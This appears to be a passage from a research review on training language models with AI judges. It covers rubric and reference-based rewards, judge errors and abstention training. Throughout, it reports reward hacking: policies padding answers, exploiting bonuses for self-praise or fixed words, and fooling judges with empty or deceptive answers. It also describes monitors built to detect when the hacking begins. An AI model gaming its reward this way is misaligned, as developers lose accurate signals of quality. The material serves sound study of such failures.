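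*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence on questions outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost twenty times as much, was the stronger judge used as a check. In medicine, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

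They suspect that fixed criteria are easy to exploit, especially generic ones that recur across questions. So at each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for all answers to a question to keep the scores comparable. With half removed, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% in science and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% when all criteria were kept. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak. The peak hardly changed, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from the method.

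### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare the model's answers to medical questions from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel's three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

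| Average rating without the rubric (1–7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria that require some content or feature carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria they satisfied fell slightly. Answers almost tripled in length.

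Longer answers also contained more false claims. But the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many of the criteria requiring content the answer met. This suggests that the policy added errors mainly by making more claims, and that the rubric did little to discourage this.

The comparison without the rubric also has weaknesses. The judges had instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to rate conciseness separately. These instructions favour the original model's short answers. The judges also graded without a reference, which was unreliable in earlier experiments. On HealthBench questions, where criteria against errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The training probably made answers worse in some respects, but how much worse depends on how much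 readers mind length.

A stronger training judge reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Which biases a policy picks up early

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time to the reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a particular feature. They tracked the ordinary score separately to see when the policy began optimizing for the bonus instead.

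Across four features and two sets of questions, the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover it in time, which fits the idea of exposure.

The timing of the hacking varied widely. Wang and colleagues compared it with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has a given feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it, so a value above 1 means the feature tends to accompany good answers.

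| Questions | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Praise of its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Praise of its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |

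On both sets of questions, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with good answers, probably because training on the ordinary score already makes such features more common. This is only a correlation across six runs, but it may explain why padding is so frequent, since longer answers tend to satisfy more criteria.

Hacking was still harmful when it started late. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. With the bonus for self-praise, it ended at 36.1, below its score before training. The policies trained with the other two bonuses scored 43.2 and 44.4.

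Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the ordinary score. By comparing early answers with late ones, it located the start to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately detected no hacking in three runs.

### Which errors a better judge removes

Empty answers are the easiest exploit to remove, because a judge can reject them without knowing the subject. Zhao and colleagues retrained judges on 20,000 opening sentences cut from model solutions and labelled wrong. The false accept rate for empty answers fell to nearly zero, even for strings that weren't in the training data. Huang and colleagues had similar success with a judge that gives its verdict directly, without written reasoning that an answer could steer. Throughout training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of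 GPT-4o's estimate. Lyu and colleagues' policies never exploited a smaller judge of the same type.

A larger or newer judge is not necessarily more robust. When Huang and colleagues tested judges with deceptive answers, a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% on average, and a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12%. Lyu and colleagues found that one recent Qwen judge accepted a particular empty answer on 85% of problems, while another accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%. Developers therefore need to test a judge on deceptive and empty answers as well as ordinary ones.

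A better judge removes only part of the padding that rubrics encourage. It gives less undeserved credit, but it can't enforce a criterion that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults or giving such criteria more weight, though they haven't tested either. Listing everything an answer should avoid is also harder than listing what it should include.

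A correct reference guards best against plausible wrong answers, at least for questions with short answers, because a wrong number doesn't match the right one however convincing the working is. In Zhou's experiments without a reference, a larger judge helped little, and only a judge that worked out its own answer rejected nearly all the mistakes. A developer who drops the reference therefore needs a judge that can solve the problem or check the solution, and still has to guard against empty answers.

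## Which way of grading trains the better model?

A correct reference makes judges more accurate on most tasks, but the judge that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may not train the better model. One fine-tuned mathematics judge graded ordinary answers better than the original did, yet the policy trained against it still learned to fool it with meaningless strings. A more direct test is to train the same model twice on the same questions and change only the judge's input.

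### The original comparison

Two rewards from *Rubrics as Rewards* have become the usual baselines for this test. In Direct-Likert, the judge reads the question and the answer and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Reference-Likert, the tolerant 1-to-10 rating described earlier, also gives the judge a reference answer to use as a benchmark.

The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others, using the benchmark's physician-written criteria.

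| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate the expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a reference (Direct-Likert) | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference (Reference-Likert) | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model drafted without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model drafted from the reference | 35.9% |
| Judge with a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Training with a judge that had the reference scored almost 8 points higher than training with the judge alone. The reference also helped much more when the judge graded against it than when the policy learned to copy it.

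*Rubrics as Rewards* describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than Reference-Likert. A lead of 0.3 points on 1,000 questions is too small to support that, and a rubric that another model drafted without the reference led to a score of only 31.1%. The results do suggest that criteria written without any expert's help did about as well as the expert's answer. Perhaps the judge mainly uses the reference to see what a complete answer should cover.

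Two features of the test favour grading with a reference. Physicians vetted the expert answers and wrote the test criteria, so a judge that sees the reference gets a hint about what earns credit on the test. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, also graded the paper's main tests.

A stronger judge did not make up for a missing reference. In separate runs without a reference on medical questions, the trained policy scored 22.0% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 24.9% with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and 25.3% with GPT-4o-mini.

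### A reversal in physics

Yang and colleagues used the same two rewards in their physics study, with the tolerant and reference-free prompts described earlier. They first trained each model to imitate the reference solutions, then trained it with GRPO. For the test, a different model from the training judge compared the final answers with the correct ones, without seeing the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of sub-questions each model answered correctly, averaged over problems.

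| Test set | Base model | Untrained | Rewarded for the right final answer | Judge without a reference | Judge with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.0 | 32.8 | 37.1 | 33.2 |
| PhysReason | Qwen3-VL-4B | 28.6 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 32.0 |
| PhysReason | Gemma-3-12B | 19.3 | 22.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 |
| PHYSICS | Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.5 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| PHYSICS | Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
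| PHYSICS | Gemma-3-12B | 13.2 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 16.1 |

Grading by the judge without a reference produced the better model in all six comparisons. It also produced a better model than grading with the answer key in all six, which is harder to explain if a judge is a poor substitute for the key.

These differences are uncertain because the PhysReason test has only 120 problems. The largest gap, 3.9 points, equals the credit for fewer than five problems. The gap is about two problems for Gemma and less than one for the smaller Qwen model. The choice of problems alone makes each average uncertain by three or four points, though comparing two models on the same problems reduces this uncertainty somewhat.

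Yang and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds only for their own method, and its three results had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If the two judges' results vary as much, the seed alone would give the difference between them a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Six wins out of six would have a 1 in 64 probability by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they share test problems and base models.

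The results by problem type add to the doubt. For the larger Qwen model, most of the gap came from easy problems, where the model trained without a reference scored 43.8% and the model trained with one scored 31.0%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. For the smaller Qwen model, training with a reference gave better results on medium problems (26.0% against 20.2%) and difficult ones (15.8% against 9.7%), but much worse results on recall questions. If references really did harm training in physics, one would expect them to lower scores on similar types of problems in both models.

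The experiment found no large benefit from giving the judge a reference answer. That alone is surprising, because judges usually grade science questions much better when they can see the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues also let the two Qwen models answer each problem up to 100 times and counted the best attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the models trained with a reference fell below the untrained ones. They had become better at a single attempt but had lost some of the rarer solutions that can turn up over many attempts. Allowing them to depart from the reference therefore did not preserve the variety of their solutions. The models rewarded only for the right final answer declined in the same way, so this loss can occur without a judge that reads a reference.

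### Open-ended chat, with a guided judge

The strongest evidence for using references comes from ordinary instructions, such as requests to explain, rewrite or summarise text. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) first looked for a good way to show a judge a reference, then used that method in training. Their judges choose the better of two answers.

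The RefMatch prompt has the judge pick the answer that is closer to the reference in meaning and style. The RefEval prompt has it pick the answer that follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and as an example of success. RefEval is still fairly strict, because the judge must consider how closely each answer matches the reference and should discourage content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". An answer that adds a true and useful point can therefore lose to one that leaves it out.

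Shi and colleagues tested 11 open-weight judges on 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. GPT-4o wrote most of the reference answers. On average, the judges agreed with people on 79.1% of pairs with the RefEval prompt, 77.7% with RefMatch, and 73.7% with a similar prompt that had no reference. Agreement was only 74.0% and 74.8% with two older prompts that supplied a reference but gave little guidance on its use, so most of the gain came from telling the judge what to do with the reference.

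RefEval also helped on pairs where the worse answer had an engaging tone or attractive formatting, raising average accuracy from 67.8% without a reference to 74.9%.

Weak judges gained most. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, it scored 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch, compared with 86.8% without a reference. A judge as capable as the reference's author thus seems to score slightly lower when it looks for similarity to the reference. The reference author's ability also matters. On four of the five test sets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 83.4% with references from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% with none.

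DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers for 60,000 instructions, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model then wrote five answers to each instruction, judged every pair itself, and trained with DPO to prefer its best answer over its worst. The table compares ways of choosing the best and worst answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

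| How the best and worst answers are chosen | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval / Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage, imitation only | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Shared words with the reference | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| The model's own verdict, no reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| The model's own verdict, RefEval | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
| Separate reward model, no reference | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |

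Averaged over the two models, RefEval beat the model's own verdicts without a reference by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. It beat imitation alone by 20.2 and 17.1 points. The AlpacaEval gains are well outside that benchmark's margin of error, which is under a point. The margin on Arena-Hard is two to three points, so the 2.3-point gain for Qwen could be chance.

The separate reward model in the bottom row had learned from preference data and saw no reference, yet it trained models about as good as RefEval did. Using a better judge therefore worked about as well as giving a weak judge a reference.

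Counting shared words is a very crude reward, but it raised Llama's Arena-Hard score by almost 10 points, about as much as Llama's own verdicts without a reference did. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references, scores 94.9 on that benchmark. A model that starts far below DeepSeek-V3 can gain a lot just by writing more like it, and RefEval's rule against extra content does such a model little harm.

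All these scores come from AI judges, which can be wrong in the policy's favour. In earlier experiments, policies learned to win such benchmarks with deceptive text, and Shi and colleagues report no human ratings of their trained models. A blinded comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives some reassurance about AI-judged gains in general. The majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the untrained one in 13.3%. Human raters also favoured the trained model, by 50.7% to 8.7% with many more ties, though they were not experts and the sample was small.

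### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the physics result is a near-tie. The gains from references in medicine and on AlpacaEval are larger than the physics differences and were measured on more questions. If so, the only thing left to explain is why the reference helped so little in physics.

In other work, the results depend partly on the judge's own ability to check an answer. *ExpRL* (2026) measured how often judges of different sizes misplaced answers when ranking them. On mathematics, a Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters misplaced 18.2% with a correct reference, 38.5% without one and 50.2% with a wrong one. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, misplaced about half with or without the correct reference, so it was too weak to use one. On programming tasks, the rates were low in all three conditions, and slightly lowest without a reference. The paper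 attributes this to the judge's ability to infer from the code and the task whether the program works.

This explains why Shi and colleagues' small judges benefited so much. But it makes the physics result more surprising, because a physics solution is more like a mathematics solution than a program whose function is clear from its code.

Ties between rewards may explain more. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) separates a judge's accuracy from its usefulness in training, and measures two kinds of tie: the share of answer pairs in a group with the same reward, and the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Suppose a judge gives seven of eight answers a 4 and the last a 3. GRPO can learn from this group because the rewards aren't all the same, but 21 of its 28 pairs are tied, so the policy learns nothing about which of the seven is best.

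Giving the judge a reference answer could produce more ties on hard problems. If all eight answers are wrong, a judge that sees the correct answer may give all of them a 1, which is accurate but leaves the model nothing to learn from. A judge without it may still give higher marks to the answers with better derivations. Yang and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer would have left 29.9% of groups with identical rewards in a run with the larger Qwen model. Their scores fit this explanation fairly well. In five of the six comparisons, the judge without a reference came first, the judge with one second, and the answer key last. But the explanation remains a guess, because they don't report how often either judge gave tied marks.

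The problem should be smaller in Shi and colleagues' set-up, where ten comparisons among five answers give a finer ranking than a single mark from 1 to 5. This problem can't be the whole explanation, because the medical experiment also used single marks and the reference helped there. The tests also differ, since a medical rubric or a chat benchmark gives credit for coverage and presentation, which a reference shows throughout, while the physics test checks only the final answers.

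Agnihotri and Kapoor note that a judge's score on standard benchmarks poorly predicts how well it trains a model. Their calibrated judge, which graded without references, did slightly worse than the answer key only on problems that the policy mostly failed. The explanation from ties predicts the opposite for hard problems. The result also suggests that a judge's usefulness without a reference depends as much on how it was built as on the subject.

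### Rewards for beating the reference

None of the rewards described so far is higher for an answer that surpasses the reference than for one that matches it. Whether a reward can be depends on what it measures. Two rewards that treat a copy of the reference alike can differ on a better answer, with one rising and the other falling.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to tell reference answers from the policy's answers. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from the references. If the judge sees equal numbers of both, the best possible estimate for an answer y is

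D(y) = r(y) / (r(y) + g(y)),

where r(y) is the probability that the reference's author would write y and g(y) is the probability that the policy would. A policy that writes exactly like the author earns 0.5 on every answer. An improvement that the author would never write has r(y) = 0 and earns nothing. A real judge is less exact and may not notice the difference, but the reward still aims at likeness.

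*Writing-RL* (2025) trains models to write long texts and gives the policy a positive reward when the judge prefers its text to a high-quality reference. An improvement on the reference should therefore earn more than a copy of it. Because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, the paper puts the policy's text second, so it has to be clearly better to win.

| Reward | Copy of the reference | Improvement that the judge recognises |
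|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 10, with 10 for equal quality | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of coming from the reference's author | About 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Probability of beating the reference | About 0.5 | Near 1 |

Placing the policy's text second means it has to win by a wider margin, but this doesn't help the judge tell a real improvement from a persuasive mistake.

A fixed reference also becomes less useful for training once the policy beats it regularly. If the policy wins 95% of its comparisons, only 34% of groups of eight answers contain both wins and losses, and at 98% only 15% do. To keep the policy improving, the developer therefore has to replace the reference with one that is harder to beat.

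*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes a method that does this automatically. It picks one of the policy's answers at random as the standard and has the judge compare each of the others with it, in both orders. For eight answers this takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 56. The standard rises as the policy improves, and no expert's text limits it. But nothing outside the judge checks whether the standard is correct, so a shared mistake can become the new standard too.

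*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) takes a middle course by adding the reference to the group of answers that GRPO compares. Suppose eight answers average 0.5 and the reference scores 0.95. The group's mean rises to 0.55, so an answer that scored 0.52 falls from just above the mean to just below it. Answers therefore need a higher score to beat the mean, but one that scores higher than the reference still gets the largest advantage.

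Huang and colleagues, in their work on natural-language feedback, compare a reward for beating a reference with Direct-Likert. They trained the policies on 7,500 chat prompts, with a large Qwen model as the judge and GPT-4o's answers as the references. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.9 across the benchmarks with the reference-beating reward and 35.8 with Direct-Likert. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.0 and 63.0, respectively.

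The advantage was uneven, since Direct-Likert trained the better model on creative writing and the older version of Arena-Hard for both base models. The comparison also changes two things at once, because one judge saw a reference and chose a winner while the other gave a mark without seeing a reference. Grading with a rubric written for each prompt, without comparing answers to GPT-4o's, led to averages of 40.1 and 67.1, so the gain did not require beating a reference. GPT-4o judged all the tests, which may have favoured a policy trained against GPT-4o's answers.

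### Has a trained model overtaken the reference's author?

None of these experiments shows a trained model doing better on an independent measure than whoever wrote its reference answers, and most could not have shown this.

Shi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they also report DeepSeek-V3's own scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, while the models trained with RefEval scored at most 73.1 and 74.1. Those models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so their size may have limited their scores more than the grading did.

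Shi and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with ones by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4 with RefEval, and from 67.5 to 42.6 when the judge saw no reference. The second drop must have come from the first stage of training, in which Llama imitated the references. The physics models also began by imitating reference solutions, including those later trained with a reference-free judge.

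The physics test could not show that a trained model had improved on the reference, because it counts the reference's final answer as correct by definition. The reference therefore scores 100%, and a trained model that corrects a mistake in it loses a point.

In the medical experiment, the policy trained with Reference-Likert did far better than one that imitated expert answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives no score for the experts' own answers, however, so the result doesn't show whether the policy surpassed the experts. Similarly, Huang and colleagues list no score in their main results for GPT-4o, which wrote their references. Their win rates are against the benchmarks' standard opponents and don't settle whether a policy overtook GPT-4o.

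DeepSeekMath-V2 is still the closest thing to a positive result. It trained without reference solutions and outscored the best human at the Putnam competition, but there was no single author for it to surpass.

A suitable test needs questions whose answers people can check without the reference, such as programming problems with thorough unit tests, and references that are known to be wrong on some of them. It should also report results separately for the questions the references get wrong, because an overall score can hide progress beyond the expert. Suppose the references are right on 900 of 1,000 questions. A policy that corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes but gets 60 of the other questions wrong scores 880, which is below the expert's 900 even though the policy has learned 40 correct answers that strict grading would have marked wrong.

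## Does the trained model inherit the judge's limits?

A judge's competence limits the reward a policy can earn during training. No judge is present when the trained policy answers a new question, so the judge's limits matter then only if training has passed them on. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to measure how a grader affects a policy's later answers to new questions. The grader's verdicts on single answers had almost no effect, but its tendency to reject a whole kind of question had a large effect.

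### Learning when to abstain

The researchers trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each standard run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three datasets (PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open), with about 750 other questions for testing. The researchers scored the test answers the same way, but with true verdicts from an answer key and an audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a 100-point scale, this true reward is 100 if the policy answers every question correctly and 50 if it always abstains.

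The graders differed greatly in their knowledge of the correct answers. One was the answer key. Sonnet and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters graded without a reference, though one of the five, Qwen3.5-9B, also graded with the reference in some runs. Another grader was a vote among answers the policy had given before training. The researchers also built artificial graders and placed their errors by hand.

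### Single verdicts had little effect on new questions

One artificial grader accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash, a scrambled code computed from the question and the answer, fell in a fixed 35% of its range. This left no general rule that a policy could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, about the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted for individual questions. Real judges had a similar effect. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was 3 points.

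Correct verdicts carried over to the trained model no better. To measure this, Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least, on as many questions as the trained policy did. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained version on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but neither lead is clearly different from zero.

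Training with the three well-informed graders changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Training on the policy's own vote, which contains no outside knowledge, also changed some answers in both directions. After subtracting that effect, the graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer in a hundred.

Errors carried over to new questions when the policy could recognise the pattern behind them. For several kinds of error, the table gives the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions, so 0 means nothing carried over and 1 means everything did.

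| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Copies one judge's rejections of right answers | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on certain question types | 0.77–0.87 |

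The hash grader's errors are systematic by the definition Gupta and Joshi use, because they depend on the response. The policy learned to trigger these errors on the training questions, but it could not do so on new questions because it had no way to compute the hash.

The form of an answer carries over easily because it doesn't depend on the question. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still attempted, it then got about a third right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. The judge's stylistic preference therefore helped more here than a complete set of correct answers, although the audit graded a few of the long answers leniently.

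### Twelve former-state capitals

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire 32 times out of 32. After training with the Qwen judge at a high acceptance threshold, it replied "I don't know". It did the same for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had named correctly before, including those of Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, though none of these questions was in the training set. It still answered almost every question about the capital of a present-day country.

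Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge had some knowledge of the subject, since it gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right for the Roman Republic, but at this threshold it accepted only answers it rated above about 0.98.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a lower threshold, where it accepts as many answers as the answer key does. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals outside the training set when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Each version had only three runs, but Llama lost far more capitals in every run with the twelve rejected than in any run with them accepted.

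A similar experiment with the stricter rejections of another judge, Mistral, varied the number of rejected answers:

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The policies also separated the two kinds of question more sharply than their judges did. At the highest threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 46% of Llama's correct answers about present-day capitals and 84% of those about capitals of former states. The Llama policy trained with that judge refused 5% and 89% of those questions, respectively. The reward scheme partly explains this. If a policy treats all questions of one kind alike, it gains by answering them all when the judge accepts more than half of its answers, and by refusing them all when the judge accepts fewer. This may also be why four rejections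 had such a large effect. Llama got another five of the 17 questions wrong, and a strict grader rejects nearly all wrong answers, so about nine of the 17 answers, more than half, earned nothing. But the reward scheme can't be the full explanation, because a rule based only on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

Training had changed how often Llama answered more than it had changed Llama's knowledge. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama policies trained at the highest threshold gave the right capital for 95% of the former states they had refused to answer about.

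### Why accuracy and a jury missed the loss

A developer would normally monitor accuracy and the share of questions that the policy refuses. Neither reveals a lost category, because a strict judge mainly changes which questions the policy refuses. Yue and Vance compared policies trained with the judges to policies trained with a grader that rejected right answers at random, matching their rates of abstention. The first group refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions and the second 26.6. But Llama lost 89–98% of the former-state capitals with the judges, and about 50% with random rejections.

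A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. At the strictest setting, the jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies lost 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. Overall, though, the jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. A less strict jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train with it.

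The losses extend beyond capitals. Yue and Vance tested the policies on 2,569 further questions, including ones that asked which country a place is in. Before training, Llama had answered 85 of these correctly and almost without variation. Policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of those 85, while policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42% and policies trained with the answer key refused 3%. A developer can find such losses in advance by having the judge score answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question.

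### What a low or high threshold costs

Each judge returned a probability that an answer was right, and the researchers chose the threshold above which the answer was accepted. The table shows Llama's results on PopQA with the Qwen judge.

| Threshold | Right answers rejected before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers per 100 new questions after training | True reward | Former-state capitals refused |
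|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 18 | 81.7 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 6 | 81.0 | 42% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 2 | 74.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | Under 1 | 69.0 | 98% |

With the low threshold of 0.50, Llama almost never abstained and gave 18 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removed two thirds of those mistakes and barely changed the true reward. But at that threshold the policy had already stopped answering 42% of the questions about former-state capitals on average, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%.

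The best threshold also depends on the policy. Qwen could answer fewer questions correctly than Llama, and with the low threshold it gave 31 wrong answers per hundred. Raising the threshold to about 0.90 cut these to 9 and increased Qwen's true reward from 65.5 to 70.4, but also lost 15% of the former-state capitals.

Much of the damage at high thresholds comes from the strictness of the threshold, not from limits in the judge's competence. About 83% of Llama's untrained answers were right. A grader that accepts only 37% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or about 55%, of the right ones, however much it knows. When the researchers asked the Qwen judge the TriviaQA questions, it correctly answered 67–81% of those where it had rejected a right answer. Its uneven confidence determined which right answers the strict threshold made it reject.

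### The policy's own vote as the grader

If little of a grader's knowledge carries over to the policy, the policy might learn as much from a grader with no extra knowledge. Yue and Vance collected 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". They fixed these votes before training so the policy could not change the answer key.

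| Policy and questions | Untrained | Own vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 50.7 | 57.7 | 55.1 |
| Llama, PopQA | 80.7 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 61.1 | 60.9 | 59.8 |

On average, training with the vote gave only 0.2 points less true reward than training with the answer key. The policies trained with the vote also lost only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals. But the average favors the vote because the answer key for NQ-open is poor. That key matches strings against short references and rejects 37–39% of the answers that the audit counts as right. Four of six Qwen runs with it ended in a policy that answered "I don't know" to everything, and the table excludes those runs. On the two datasets with better keys, the vote was about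 1.2 points behind on average.

Most of that shortfall comes from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the policy was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, they were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded many wrong answers. Requiring 27 to agree closed the gap. A developer needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold, so the method isn't completely free of labels.

The vote works because the policy already has most of what it needs to decide when to answer. The facts are isolated, so learning that an answer about Kazakhstan was right does little to help the policy judge its answer about Yugoslavia. But it can apply its own confidence to a new question, and both the vote and the answer key train it to do that.

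These results count against the claim that the judge's competence becomes the policy's ceiling, at least for short facts. If it did, replacing the policy's own vote with a nearly perfect answer key should have raised the policy's score much more. The policies did not reach the key's level of knowledge either. Llama would have scored 89.9 on PopQA if it had answered every question it could get right and abstained on the rest, but training with the key brought it only to 83.7. The limit was mostly the policy's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Better graders still helped somewhat. Policies trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points more than those trained on their own vote, and policies whose judge saw the reference scored 3.1 more. Sonnet also did the audit, which may have favoured the policies trained with it.

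The models had little room to learn new skills, because answers were limited to 32 tokens with no written reasoning, and a penalty kept each policy close to its untrained version. Without that penalty, two Llama runs with a judge at a low threshold ended up answering 39% of new questions correctly, down from 75%, so a judge's errors can do much more harm than the main results suggest. The researchers also wrote their list of capitals after noticing the judges' rejections in the training data, and both lost categories come from one dataset. They tried to extend the study to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster by category there, so they could not test whether such losses carry over.

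### Policies that outperformed their judges

A policy can carry over more from learning to reason, because one method can solve many problems. On the hardest level of the mathematics test, the policy that Agnihotri and Kapoor trained with their calibrated judge improved from 44.8% to 51.7%. But the judge was far larger than the policy, so the experiment can't show whether a policy can surpass its judge.

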